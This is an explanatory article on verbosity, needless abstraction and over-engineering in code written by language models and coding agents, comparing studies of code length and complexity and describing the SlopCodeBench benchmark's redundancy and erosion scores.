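# Verbosity, needless abstraction and over-engineering in model-written code

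## Needed and unneeded code

Over-engineering means building more structure, generality or protection than a task calls for. Programmers have complained about it in each other's code for decades, and they now complain about it in code from language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such code often works, but it also often comes with classes, options, safety checks and comments that nobody requested. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users did not trust the output.

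### Programming terms

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it. An interface lists the functions a class must offer, without their code, so that a program can swap one class for another. When a function cannot continue, for instance because it would have to divide by zero, it raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless a piece of code called a handler catches it. A test is a short program that runs some code and compares the result with the expected one.

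A codebase is all the source code of a project. Programmers usually change it through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before merging. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) lists five roles for the pull request: integrating the change, reviewing it, recording the reasons for it, establishing who is responsible for it, and letting outsiders contribute. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent decides not only how to do the task, but also how to explore the code, how to check the result and what precautions to take.

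### How models learn to write code

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing and code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as learning the statistical patterns of programming languages. The pretraining data includes programmers' habits, both good and bad.

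Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model on examples of requests with suitable responses. These examples can be whole working sessions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers recorded edits, tool calls and test outcomes so that it would learn the cycle of editing, running and testing as well as the finished answer.

The next stage is learning from preferences. People or other models compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The reward model only approximates what people want, and its training data are noisy.

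Learning from test results replaces the judgement with a check. The model writes code and earns a reward if the code passes its tests. Developers often combine the two methods. Trinity's team used objective checks where a task allowed them and a learned reward model elsewhere. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, lists the main stages in the same order, with some extra steps between pretraining and fine-tuning.

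### One request, two answers

Suppose an online shop shows the average rating of each product, and a programmer asks a model for a function that averages a list of ratings. The shop calls the function only for products with at least one rating, so the list is never empty. In the language Python, one line under the function's name does the job:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
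```

Here `sum` adds up the list, `len` counts its items and the slash divides. The next version returns the same number for every list of ratings that the shop can supply:

```python
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod  # Import tools for interfaces

class AverageCalculator(ABC):  # Interface for average calculators
    @abstractmethod  # Subclasses must define this method
    def calculate(self, values):  # Calculate the average
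        pass  # Do nothing

class MeanCalculator(AverageCalculator):  # Calculator for the mean
    def __init__(self, decimals=None):  # Create the calculator
        self.decimals = decimals  # Store the number of decimals

    def calculate(self, values):  # Calculate the average
        try:  # Try to calculate the average
            if not isinstance(values, list):  # Check for a list
                raise TypeError("Expected a list")  # Raise an error
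            if not all(isinstance(v, (int, float)) for v in values):  # Check for numbers
                raise TypeError("Expected numbers")  # Raise an error
            total = sum(values)  # Add up the values
            count = len(values)  # Count the values
            result = total / count  # Divide the total by the count
            if self.decimals is not None:  # Check for rounding
                result = round(result, self.decimals)  # Round the result
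            return result  # Return the result
        except Exception:  # Handle any error
            return 0.0  # Return zero on error
```

That is 22 lines against two, and the surplus is of several kinds.

| Kind | Meaning | In the example | What would make it necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless abstraction | A class, interface, layer or helper that serves no present requirement | `AverageCalculator` and `MeanCalculator` | The shop switches between several kinds of average |
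| Speculative generality | Flexibility for future needs that nobody has stated | The `decimals` option | The request asks for rounded ratings |
| Unnecessary guard | A check, fallback or handler for a failure that the evidence rules out | The type checks; the handler that returns 0.0 | Ratings arrive as text; the list can be empty |
| Verbosity | More lines than the same behaviour needs | `total`, `count` and `result` | Later lines use these values again |
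| Narrating comment | A comment that repeats the adjacent code in words | Every comment | Nothing; a useful comment would give a reason |

A model can also over-edit existing code, which means changing more of it than the request requires. For example, it might rename the shop's other functions while adding this one.

The type checks in the long version do not even protect the shop, because the handler a few lines further down catches the exceptions they raise and returns 0.0. If a fault elsewhere passes in text instead of numbers, the long function gives the product a rating of zero, while the short one stops with an error that somebody will notice.

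Wang and colleagues sorted surplus in much the same way when they studied patches (sets of code changes) that passed their tests but were longer than the human fix. They used the labels "overly defensive", "scope creep", "excessive documentation", "verbose implementation" and "overengineered". The last covers only surplus architecture, so it is narrower than over-engineering as defined here. The labels can also overlap. Under the study's instructions, the `decimals` option could count as scope creep because nobody requested it, or as overengineered because it adds a parameter for flexibility.

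### The same guard, one fact later

Nothing about the handler in itself makes it surplus. Let the shop start listing new products that have no ratings yet, and let it want 0.0 on the page for them. The short function now divides by zero and fails. A guard for the empty list has become part of the job:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values) if values else 0.0
```

Over-engineering is building more than the request *and the known facts* call for, so it can't be identified from the code alone. Luo and colleagues formalize this for precautions. They call an action *a* an unnecessary risk treatment if it is outside *M(t)*, the minimal set of actions sufficient to complete task *t*, if it serves to prevent, detect or recover from some risk *r*, and if it goes further than the treatment of *r* that the evidence *e* establishes. In the shop example, *r* is division by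 zero and *e* is the fact that every product has a rating. Since *e* rules out *r*, no treatment is needed.

Other kinds of evidence can also settle whether a check is needed. Another person or system may already be responsible for it, the user may have limited how much checking to do, or the user may have accepted the risk. To test whether agents recognize these situations, Luo and colleagues built pairs of tasks that differ in one such fact. They phrased the fact as a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never as an order, such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

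What is "known" depends on what the model can see. A chatbot that sees only the request can't tell whether the list can be empty, so a guard is a fair precaution. An agent with access to the whole codebase can check where the shop calls the function, and if those calls never pass an empty list, the same guard is unneeded.

Surplus is also a different fault from incorrectness. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes adding support for the service GitLab to a Mac application that already supported its rival GitHub. The agent proposed a cache (a store of earlier results) that the program had no use for. It also produced complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists in GitHub but not in GitLab. Doernenburg reports that the generated code worked in these cases and delivered the feature, but it would have made the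 codebase harder to change. This is one developer's account, which he presents as an anecdote, but it shows why a passing test is weak evidence that code has no surplus. Any test that gives a list of ratings to the two averaging functions above will pass both or fail both.

Code can be complicated without being over-engineered. A function that recognises leap years has to do more than check whether the year is divisible by four, because the calendar counts a century year as a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) distinguishes essential difficulties, which lie in the nature of the software, from accidental ones, which come from the current means of producing it, such as slow machines and awkward languages. Brooks classes complexity as essential. He adds that much of it comes from having to fit other people's systems, and that redesigning the software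 alone cannot remove this part.

Programmers have since stretched "accidental complexity" to cover surplus layers, which is not quite what Brooks meant. He counted classes among the real advances because they let a designer express a design without writing a lot of material that adds no information. `MeanCalculator` is a class that adds such material.

### Rules from before language models

The best-known rule against writing code before it is needed is "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI. It comes from Extreme Programming, a 1990s method for building software in small steps. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, the method's founder, Kent Beck, recalls how the rule began. His colleague Chet Hendrickson wanted to build something complicated right away because he thought the simple version would be insufficient in three weeks. Beck answered each of his arguments with "you aren't gonna need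 it".

Ron Jeffries writes in *You're NOT gonna need it!* that you should implement things when you need them, "never when you just foresee that you need them". In his example, a programmer who needs a function to read a variable should write only that function, not the matching one to change the variable. The `decimals` option breaks this rule, known as YAGNI, in the same way. But YAGNI does not excuse an incomplete solution. On the C2 wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It*, where programmers debated the principle, Beck wrote that he would not call the leap-year function finished until it passed tests for every awkward year he knew about.

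Martin Fowler's *Yagni* (2015) describes what a team loses by building a feature before it is needed. In his example, a team that sells shipping insurance is working on prices for storm risk and expects to need prices for piracy in six months. If the team builds the piracy code now and the need never comes, the work is wasted. If the need does come, the team has still delayed whatever it could have sold in the meantime, and the extra complexity has slowed every other change. If it built the right feature in the wrong way, it also has to repair it. Fowler estimates at least a two-in-three chance that such a feature is unnecessary, based on a Microsoft analysis in which only a third of features improved the metrics they targeted. The analysis covered customer-facing features, so it is weak evidence about interfaces and options inside the code. Fowler still applies the same reasoning to those,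 and considers an abstraction that makes the current code harder to understand "presumed guilty".

The rule still applies when a language model brings the effort of building close to zero, because that removes only one of Fowler's costs. Carrying and repairing the code take as much work as before, or more if nobody on the team wrote it. Beck's page includes a related argument, in a passage he had a model generate, that early structure commits a project to a guess and that this commitment is costly even when the code takes no effort to write. The argument is based on price theory and has no measurements behind it.

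Fowler and Beck list "speculative generality" among their code smells, which are signs that a working program's design may need rework. *Code Smells and Refactoring* (2020), a review of the research, defines it as code that supports future behaviour "not yet required". XP123's *Speculative Generality* describes a team that wrote an interface, an abstract class and a concrete class for every class, in case somebody wanted to extend it later. CSSEMediaWiki's *Speculative generality smell* says one sign is a method that only the tests use.

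Fowler and Beck give no precise criteria for any code smell because, in their view, no metric "rivals informed human intuition". But *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as a smell, which makes over-engineered programs hard to count.

### When building early pays

The standard objection to YAGNI is that some things are easy to add early and much harder to add later. Willison (2021) lists examples in *PAGNIs* (short for "probably are gonna need its"): a way to force users of an old mobile app to upgrade, room for pagination in API responses, creation dates on records, and detailed logs. Contributors to the C2 wiki raised concerns about translation, asking who would scatter English messages through the code of a financial application for a European multinational.

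The C2 wiki's *You Are Gonna Need It* says that YAGNI generally concerns things the customer's requirements do not call for. If the client operates in ten countries, translation is already a requirement, so YAGNI generally wouldn't rule it out. Fowler would still ask whether to build it this month, but that is a question of timing.

The rest of the objection is sound. Fowler recommends keeping error messages in a lookup table, since this is easy to do now and makes later translation much easier. He admits that YAGNI sometimes leads to a change that takes a lot of work. He thinks such cases are rare and suspects that people remember them better than the work YAGNI saves, but he gives no count.

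In Willison's strongest cases, code added later could not change what it would need to change. Nobody can add an upgrade switch to an app that is already on people's phones, or recover a date that the program never stored. Willison partly withdraws one item from his list, a tool for database queries, because it is not particularly hard to add later. The `decimals` option is unneeded for the same reason, since anyone who wants rounded ratings next year can add a call to `round` in a minute.

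A further objection is that general code is often simpler. *A Philosophy of Software Design, 2nd Edition* argues this, and recommends eliminating special cases by having the ordinary path through the code handle them. The short `average` function is an example, since it works on any non-empty list of numbers and a version tied to product ratings would be no shorter. Fowler's rule allows this kind of generality, because it applies only where preparing for the future makes the present code more complex.

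## Is model-written code longer than human code?

Several studies have compared the length of model-written and human code, and their results conflict. If models over-engineer as often as programmers complain, their code should be longer than what people write for the same task. In the largest comparison, however, the human functions were about twice as long as the models' versions. In an experiment with 20 programmers, solutions written with a model's help were 65% longer than those written without it.

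### Measures of size and complexity

*Lines of code* normally means lines that are neither blank nor only a comment. By that count, the short version of the shop's averaging code has 2 lines and the long version has 22. The comments in the long version don't add to its total because each one is at the end of a line of code.

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function. In a graph of the function, each node is a step and each edge is a possible move from one step to the next. If the graph has *E* edges, *N* nodes and *P* separate pieces, the complexity is *E* − *N* + 2*P*. For a single function, this equals the number of decision points plus one. A decision point is a place where the program can go more than one way, such as an `if` or a loop.

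The two-line `average` has no decision points, so its complexity is 1. Adding the guard for an empty list raises it to 2. In the long version, `MeanCalculator.calculate` has three `if` statements, a `for` inside the check for numbers, and an exception handler. These five decision points give it a complexity of 6. The other two functions each have a complexity of 1.

| Measure | Short version | Long version |
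|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2 | 22 |
| Functions | 1 | 3 |
| Average lines per function | 2 | 6 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 6 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 2.7 |

The largest studies report averages per function, which hide much of the extra code. The long version has eleven times as many lines as the short one, but its functions are only three times as long on average, because four of its lines are outside any function and two of its three functions do almost nothing.

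*Halstead volume* treats code as a string of tokens, each either an operator (including keywords and punctuation) or an operand (a name or value). Code with *N* tokens, *n* of them different, has volume *V* = *N* log₂ *n*. The two-line `average` has 16 tokens, 10 of them different, so its volume is about 53.

Tools differ in which tokens they count, so volumes are comparable only within one language and one study. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 42 tokens for human Python solutions to programming-contest problems, and 582 for solutions in C and C++. If a two-line function has 16 tokens, a whole contest solution can hardly have only 42, so the Python count evidently skips many tokens.

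The *maintainability index* combines the other three measures. In the standard form that Xu and colleagues give, it is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *S*

where *V* is the Halstead volume, *C* the cyclomatic complexity and *S* the number of lines. A higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Doubling *S* lowers the score by 11.2 points, as much as 49 extra decision points would, so the index mostly measures size. Xu and colleagues also define a variant that adds up to 50 points as the share of comments rises. Code with a comment on every line, like the long version above, would gain nearly all of them.

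### Where human code is longer

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found that three models wrote shorter functions than humans on average. They took 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects, gave the models each function's docstring (a short description that programmers write at the top of a function), and compared the results with the originals. Human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, compared with 6.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (a model behind the early ChatGPT), 5.2 for DeepSeek-Coder and 4.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. In Java, the human average was 13.4 lines, and the models averaged between 6.1 and 8.4.

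The same team then added 280,518 C functions in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026). For C, they replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model. The table gives their averages per function, with the three models combined.

| Language | Lines, human | Lines, models | Complexity, human | Complexity, models | Volume, human | Volume, models |
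|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 611 | 274 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 602 | 297 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1,030 | 400 |

Human code is longer and more complex in every row. Model-written code scores higher on the maintainability index, but Improta and colleagues discount this because shorter functions automatically score higher.

The Python and Java rows are based on the same functions as the 2025 paper, so only the C row is independent evidence. The averages are also unstable despite the large sample. For the same Qwen model and the same 285,249 Python functions, the average length is 4.5 lines in the 2025 paper and 7.2 in the 2026 paper. Both papers use tools that inspect code without running it, so nobody knows how many of the short functions do what the human ones do. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-Coder returned no code for 19,612 of the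 Python functions.

*MultiAIGCD* (Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen, 2025) found that human code was longer for complete programs too. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 800 problems in Python, Java and Go. The problems came from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The line counts include blank lines and comments, and the models were told not to write comments. In the one problem for which the paper prints the human program and every model's program, only the human program has several blank lines in a row. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in length was code.

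### Where model-written code is longer or more complex

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched 20 students program, most of them at master's or doctoral level. Each student solved two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each pair, one task was an algorithm problem and the other asked for a small application or feature.

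Solutions written with the assistant averaged 75.2 lines, compared with 45.6 for those written without it. They also scored higher on the study's measure of logical complexity (15.1 against 6.6) and lower on the maintainability index (76 against 86). The students took less time with the assistant, about 566 minutes in total against 703.

But 35 of the 40 assisted solutions ran, compared with only 19 of the 40 unassisted ones, and seven of the unassisted solutions were pseudocode or plain English. Students working alone could not look anything up, and some had a sound idea but could not remember the Python for it. Some of the 30-line difference between the averages must therefore be code that a working program needs.

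Individual functions averaged 11.4 lines with the assistant and 8.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the extra length seems to come from having more functions. If Saghi and colleagues had reported only averages per function, as the GitHub comparisons do, they would have shown no clear difference in length.

Xu and colleagues found that whether model-written code is more complex than human code depends on the programming language. They took 200 problems from the contest site Codeforces, along with accepted human solutions from before 2020, and had each of 11 models solve every problem 32 times. Every model's Python code had higher cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but in C and C++ every model except Gemma-3-27B wrote code with lower complexity.

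The answer also depends on the measure. In a separate run, Python solutions from all six models had a lower Halstead volume (163 to 201) than the human solutions (206). Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were in both runs, and their Python was more complex than human code by one measure but smaller by another. In C and C++, five of the six models had volumes of roughly 2,000 to 2,300, far below the human 3,857, while GPT-4.1 was slightly above it at 3,953.

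In this comparison too, the human and model programs differ in how often they solve the problem. Codeforces had accepted the human solutions, but for the six-model run the researchers required only that the code be valid in its language. They manually submitted solutions to three problems, and 7 of the 18 that the models had written from scratch passed.

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that generated solutions can be shorter than the reference solutions but more complex, according to Improta and colleagues. They also cite work in which models, under some prompts, wrote more complex SQL database queries than people did. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that results on complexity and maintainability vary between them. It lists prompt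 wording, task specification and the developer's expertise among the main influences.

### Code in real repositories

All of these experiments use code that researchers requested. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub code up to the end of 2025 for comments crediting any of 11 tools, such as "by ChatGPT". They then used rules and a language model to remove comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason, which left 19,816 files.

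A comment crediting code to a model may apply to a whole file or to one function in it, so the team worked out which code each comment referred to. A manual check of 100 functions and 100 files found that they had identified 87 of the functions and 98 of the files correctly.

They then matched this code with human code from the same repository and in the same language, as close as possible in the folder structure. The human code also had to date from a stable period before the first sign of model use in the project. The final comparison covers 36,855 functions and other small units of likely model-written code and 7,471 whole files, each with up to two human matches.

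The researchers found no statistically significant difference in lines of code, but they normally accepted a human match only if its length was within 20% of the model-written code. This removed most of any difference before they measured it, so the result cannot settle whether model-written code is longer.

Model-written and human code of similar length differed little or not at all in branching, nesting and Halstead measures. So when developers accept model-written code into a project, it is about as complex, line for line, as the human code around it. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers may have revised the models' suggestions to fit the surrounding code. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also not be typical of those who use it.

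Mao and colleagues also found that commits (saved sets of changes) containing model-written code changed fewer files and fewer lines than the human commits they were compared with. They conclude that developers used models mainly for small, local edits. The result reflects which tasks developers gave the models more than how many lines a model needs for a given task.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model was given. In the GitHub comparisons, the docstring averaged about 25 tokens for Python and Java, while the human function did what its project had needed over time. Suppose the shop's `average` had grown to skip ratings from banned accounts and give recent ratings more weight, but its docstring still read "Return the average rating". A model that saw only the docstring would write two lines, which would fulfil the request but do less than the human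 function.

Human code on GitHub has also had time to grow. In the 2025 paper, the most frequent warning about human Java code was excessive cyclomatic complexity (15,435 cases), which Cotroneo and colleagues link to mature codebases. The students in the Copilot experiment were writing first drafts, with a suggested 15 minutes per task. A model's answer can therefore look short or long depending on whether it is compared with a function maintained for years or a student's unfinished draft.

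The form of the task also affects code length. A model that has to fill in the body of one function has little room for interfaces, helper classes or extra files, while a request for a small application leaves the structure open. In the 2026 study, the instruction for C was to "complete only this function". Even with single functions, DeepSeek-Coder's Python answers triggered 64,279 warnings about classes with too few public methods, which Cotroneo and colleagues attribute to trivial or placeholder classes. The number of lines per function does not include class headers, because they lie outside the functions.

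Newer models may also write more. Improta and colleagues gave the same 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java descriptions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer gpt-oss-20B, and gpt-oss-20B wrote longer functions in both languages. In C, human functions averaged 26.4 lines and a complexity of 6.0. gpt-oss-20B came closer to those figures, at 14.5 and 4.7, than DeepSeek-Coder did, at 7.1 and 2.0. The models in all these length comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and several are much older.

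In the controlled experiments, the models gave single answers or chatted with a programmer, and none worked as a coding agent. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, is a closer test of how coding agents work.

### Do models leave out error handling?

Improta and colleagues suggest that models write shorter functions than humans because they leave out error handling, edge cases, configuration and input checks. If they are right, models have the opposite fault from the one programmers complain about, at least in isolated functions. But the measures in the table above count lines, branches and tokens, so they don't show what the missing code would have done.

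The table allows a rough check of whether models leave out guards. Guards add branches, so if models wrote the core of each function without them, their code should have noticeably fewer decision points per line than human code. Dividing the averages gives about 22 decision points per 100 lines for models and 24 for people in Python, 16 and 19 in Java, and 20 and 19 in C. Java is the only language with much of a gap in the expected direction. This suggests that the code models leave out branches about as much as the rest, but the evidence is weak because the core of a function can have many branches too.

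The warnings from the 2025 paper support part of the explanation. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder received each human function's parameter list and docstring. Across the 285,249 Python functions, DeepSeek-Coder left 111,703 parameters unused and Qwen2.5-Coder left 213,264. A parameter often carries a setting, so many of these functions probably lack an option the human version offered. But if the docstring doesn't explain a parameter, the model has little information about how to use it.

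The evidence on error handling is mixed. A security scanner flagged 13,157 missing or faulty checks for unusual conditions in the human Python code, 8,214 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 1,539 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Cotroneo and colleagues took this to confirm that human programmers frequently omit exception handling, which is nearly the opposite of the later explanation. But Qwen's functions were about a third as long as the human ones, so its code had more of these warnings per line. A low count can also mean that the code does less, since a function that never opens a file needs no check for a missing one.

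The repository study avoids part of this problem because it compares code of similar length. In that study, uncaught exceptions, and errors that the code detects but then ignores, made up a larger share of the warnings for model-written code than for human code. An uncaught exception suggests too little protection, while an ignored error means that someone added a handler that does nothing useful, much like the one in the long averaging function. Models may well write too few guards in some places and too many in others.

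Improta and colleagues' explanation is plausible for options but unproven for error handling. Testing the error-handling part would mean counting the handlers and input checks in each pair of functions and determining which ones the docstring or the surrounding project required.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

When comparing the length of two programs, it is most important that they behave the same way. Both should pass the same tests, and the tests should cover the unusual inputs that matter in practice. Otherwise, one program may be shorter only because it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues met much of this condition by comparing the human fix only with longer patches that had passed their tests.

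The human and the model also need the same information, such as that every product in the shop has a rating. The two programs should be at the same stage, either both first drafts or both reviewed.

Researchers comparing the length of model-written and human code should not match samples by length or forbid comments for one side only, because either choice partly determines the result. They should count the whole change, including new classes, imports and files, and count comments separately. They should also name the model, since gpt-oss-20B wrote about twice as many lines of C as DeepSeek-Coder for the same descriptions, and report whether it was answering a single prompt or working as an agent.

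A human program is only a point of comparison, and people over-engineer too. XP123's team had two extra layers for every class, and almost any model's code would look concise next to theirs.

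## Measuring redundant code against a human baseline

Two programs of equal length can contain very different amounts of repetition, so a program's length does not show how much of it is waste. To find waste, researchers have to check whether lines repeat other lines or do something simple in a needlessly complicated way.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compares human code with programs that coding agents wrote and then extended several times. It classifies an average of 44% of the lines in the agents' code as redundant, compared with 19% in 473 human projects. Some newer models score much closer to the human average, and one scores below it. The human projects are an imperfect baseline, and the count misses some kinds of over-engineering.

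### How SlopCodeBench works

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program that meets a specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a further specification and has to extend its own code. It does not receive the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before.

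One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. Orlanski and colleagues contrast this with an agent that builds an extensible interface at the start. That interface would be speculative generality, because the first specification mentions only Python. But YAGNI allows it one checkpoint later, when the tool must support more languages, so an agent can also keep its code in order by reorganising it then.

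The specifications describe only what a user can observe, such as commands and their output. They don't prescribe functions, classes or files, and the agent never sees the tests. Unlike the models in the GitHub comparisons, which filled in single functions, the agent chooses the whole structure and must build on it in later steps. Other benchmarks for long tasks start from a human codebase or swap in a reference solution between steps, which removes the effect of the agent's earlier decisions.

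Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. They ran 15 models, all writing Python. They told each agent to meet the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." These instructions did not include a request for maintainable code. When the researchers asked for cleaner code in a separate experiment, both of their quality scores started lower.

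A checkpoint counts as solved only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The best model, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints. Most of the model-written code therefore fails at least one test, so the comparison with human projects does not control for correctness.

### The verbosity and erosion scores

The *verbosity score* is the share of lines that are redundant. A line counts as redundant if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, or if it belongs to a passage with the same structure as another passage. If *F* is the set of lines that match a pattern, *C* the set of duplicated lines and *L* the total number of lines, then

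verbosity score = |*F* ∪ *C*| / *L*

A line that both matches a pattern and is a duplicate counts once. For example, if a 100-line file has 20 lines that match a pattern and 15 that are duplicates, with 5 lines in both groups, it has 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 redundant lines and a score of 0.30.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives examples of the patterns. One is a loop that counts through the positions in a list when it could go through the items directly. Another is code that converts data to text and immediately back again.

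The *erosion score* measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a "mass" that depends on its cyclomatic complexity *c* and its number of lines *s*:

mass = *c* × √*s*

The square root makes complexity count for more than length. The score is then

erosion score = mass of functions with *c* above 10 / mass of all functions

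Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 12 and three 25-line functions of complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, which makes 60 for all three. Only the large function is above the limit, so the score is 120/180, or 0.67.

The erosion score doesn't directly measure waste, since a program can have all its branches in one very large function and still contain no redundant lines. But such a function is hard to change, and agents often produce one by copying branches they could have shared.

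### Agents compared with 473 human projects

For the human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues collected 473 maintained Python projects from GitHub, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks, and grouped them by how many stars GitHub users had given them. The average scores in the table use the latest version of each human project and every checkpoint for which an agent produced code.

| Code | Number | Verbosity score | Erosion score |
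|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,869 checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| All human projects | 473 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Under 100 stars | 114 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 stars | 124 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 120 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Over 10,000 stars | 115 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The agents' averages are 2.3 times the human average for verbosity and twice the human average for erosion. A project's popularity makes little difference, so the gap does not depend on comparing agents with famous projects. Nor does it depend on a few bad models, since the lowest averages among the 15 models were 0.32 for verbosity and 0.49 for erosion, both from GPT 5.5.

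Individual human projects vary more. Only 18 of the 473 have a verbosity score above the agents' average. One is Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, at 0.45. Orlanski and colleagues attribute its score to the library's practice of keeping a separate implementation for each family of models. The duplication is real, but the score alone can't show whether organising the code this way is a good decision.

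These results need not conflict with those of Improta and colleagues, who found that human functions were longer and more complex on average. An agent that writes a whole program can produce many simple functions and a few huge ones, which gives a low average length and complexity but a high erosion score.

### What happens as agents extend their code

The verbosity score rose between the first and last checkpoints in 75.5% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and the erosion score rose in 77%. Among human projects with enough history to compare, 68% ended with a higher verbosity score than they started with, and 53% ended with a higher erosion score.

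The larger difference is in how fast the scores rose. Agents' verbosity scores rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with 0.0022 per sampled commit in the human projects. For erosion, the figures were 0.0264 and 0.0053. However, checkpoints and sampled commits are not equivalent. A checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small, new program. The human figures come from up to 30 commits chosen at random from a project's history. In a large codebase, even a big change affects only a small share of the lines, so the score would move slowly whoever wrote the code.

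The agents' rate of increase also implies that most of the gap between agents and human projects exists in the first version, before the agent has extended anything. Problems have 5.4 checkpoints on average, so a rise of 0.0144 per checkpoint adds only about 0.06 between the first version and the last, compared with a gap of 0.25.

Almost all the redundancy added at later checkpoints is duplication, which grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Orlanski gives an example in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 was building a simulator for digital circuits and had written a 65-line function, `parse_literal`, to read values such as binary numbers. The next checkpoint introduced a third logic value, X, alongside 0 and 1. The agent wrote a second function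 of 75 lines, `parse_3val_literal`, with the same structure and error messages. Orlanski estimates that one function with an extra option would have saved more than 60 lines. The agent later added over 4,500 lines of other code without merging the two functions.

Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar in a command-line program for managing computing resources. The program's first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the model had replaced this with a handwritten loop with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

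This is close to the opposite of needless abstraction such as `AverageCalculator` in the shop example. In the circuit simulator, a new requirement called for some shared structure that the agent didn't build. A model can have both faults, but an instruction to "keep it simple" might reduce one and worsen the other.

The average cost of a checkpoint also grew by a factor of 2.2 between the start and the end of a problem. This doesn't prove redundancy raised the cost, because by the end the programs also do more and the agent has more code to read.

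### Newer models

The 15 models in the paper date from spring 2026 or earlier. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes several later models, and the table gives their scores as of late 2026. The release dates come from *Bench the Weights* (2026), a separate benchmark. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Effort | Verbosity score | Erosion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
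| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Extra high | 0.316 | 0.561 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Medium | 0.229 | 0.701 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Extra high | 0.158 | 0.559 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Medium | 0.347 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Extra high | 0.240 | 0.495 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Medium | 0.218 | 0.704 |

GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting has a lower verbosity score than the human average of 0.19, so by this measure, not every leading model still writes more redundant code than people do. Erosion has improved less. The lowest erosion score among the newer models is 0.467, from Claude Fable 5.1, which is still well above the human figure of 0.34. The leaderboard does not yet have results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November.

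Extra reasoning seems to help, but it is expensive. With the same version of its coding tool, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.99 per checkpoint at medium effort and $4.17 at extra high.

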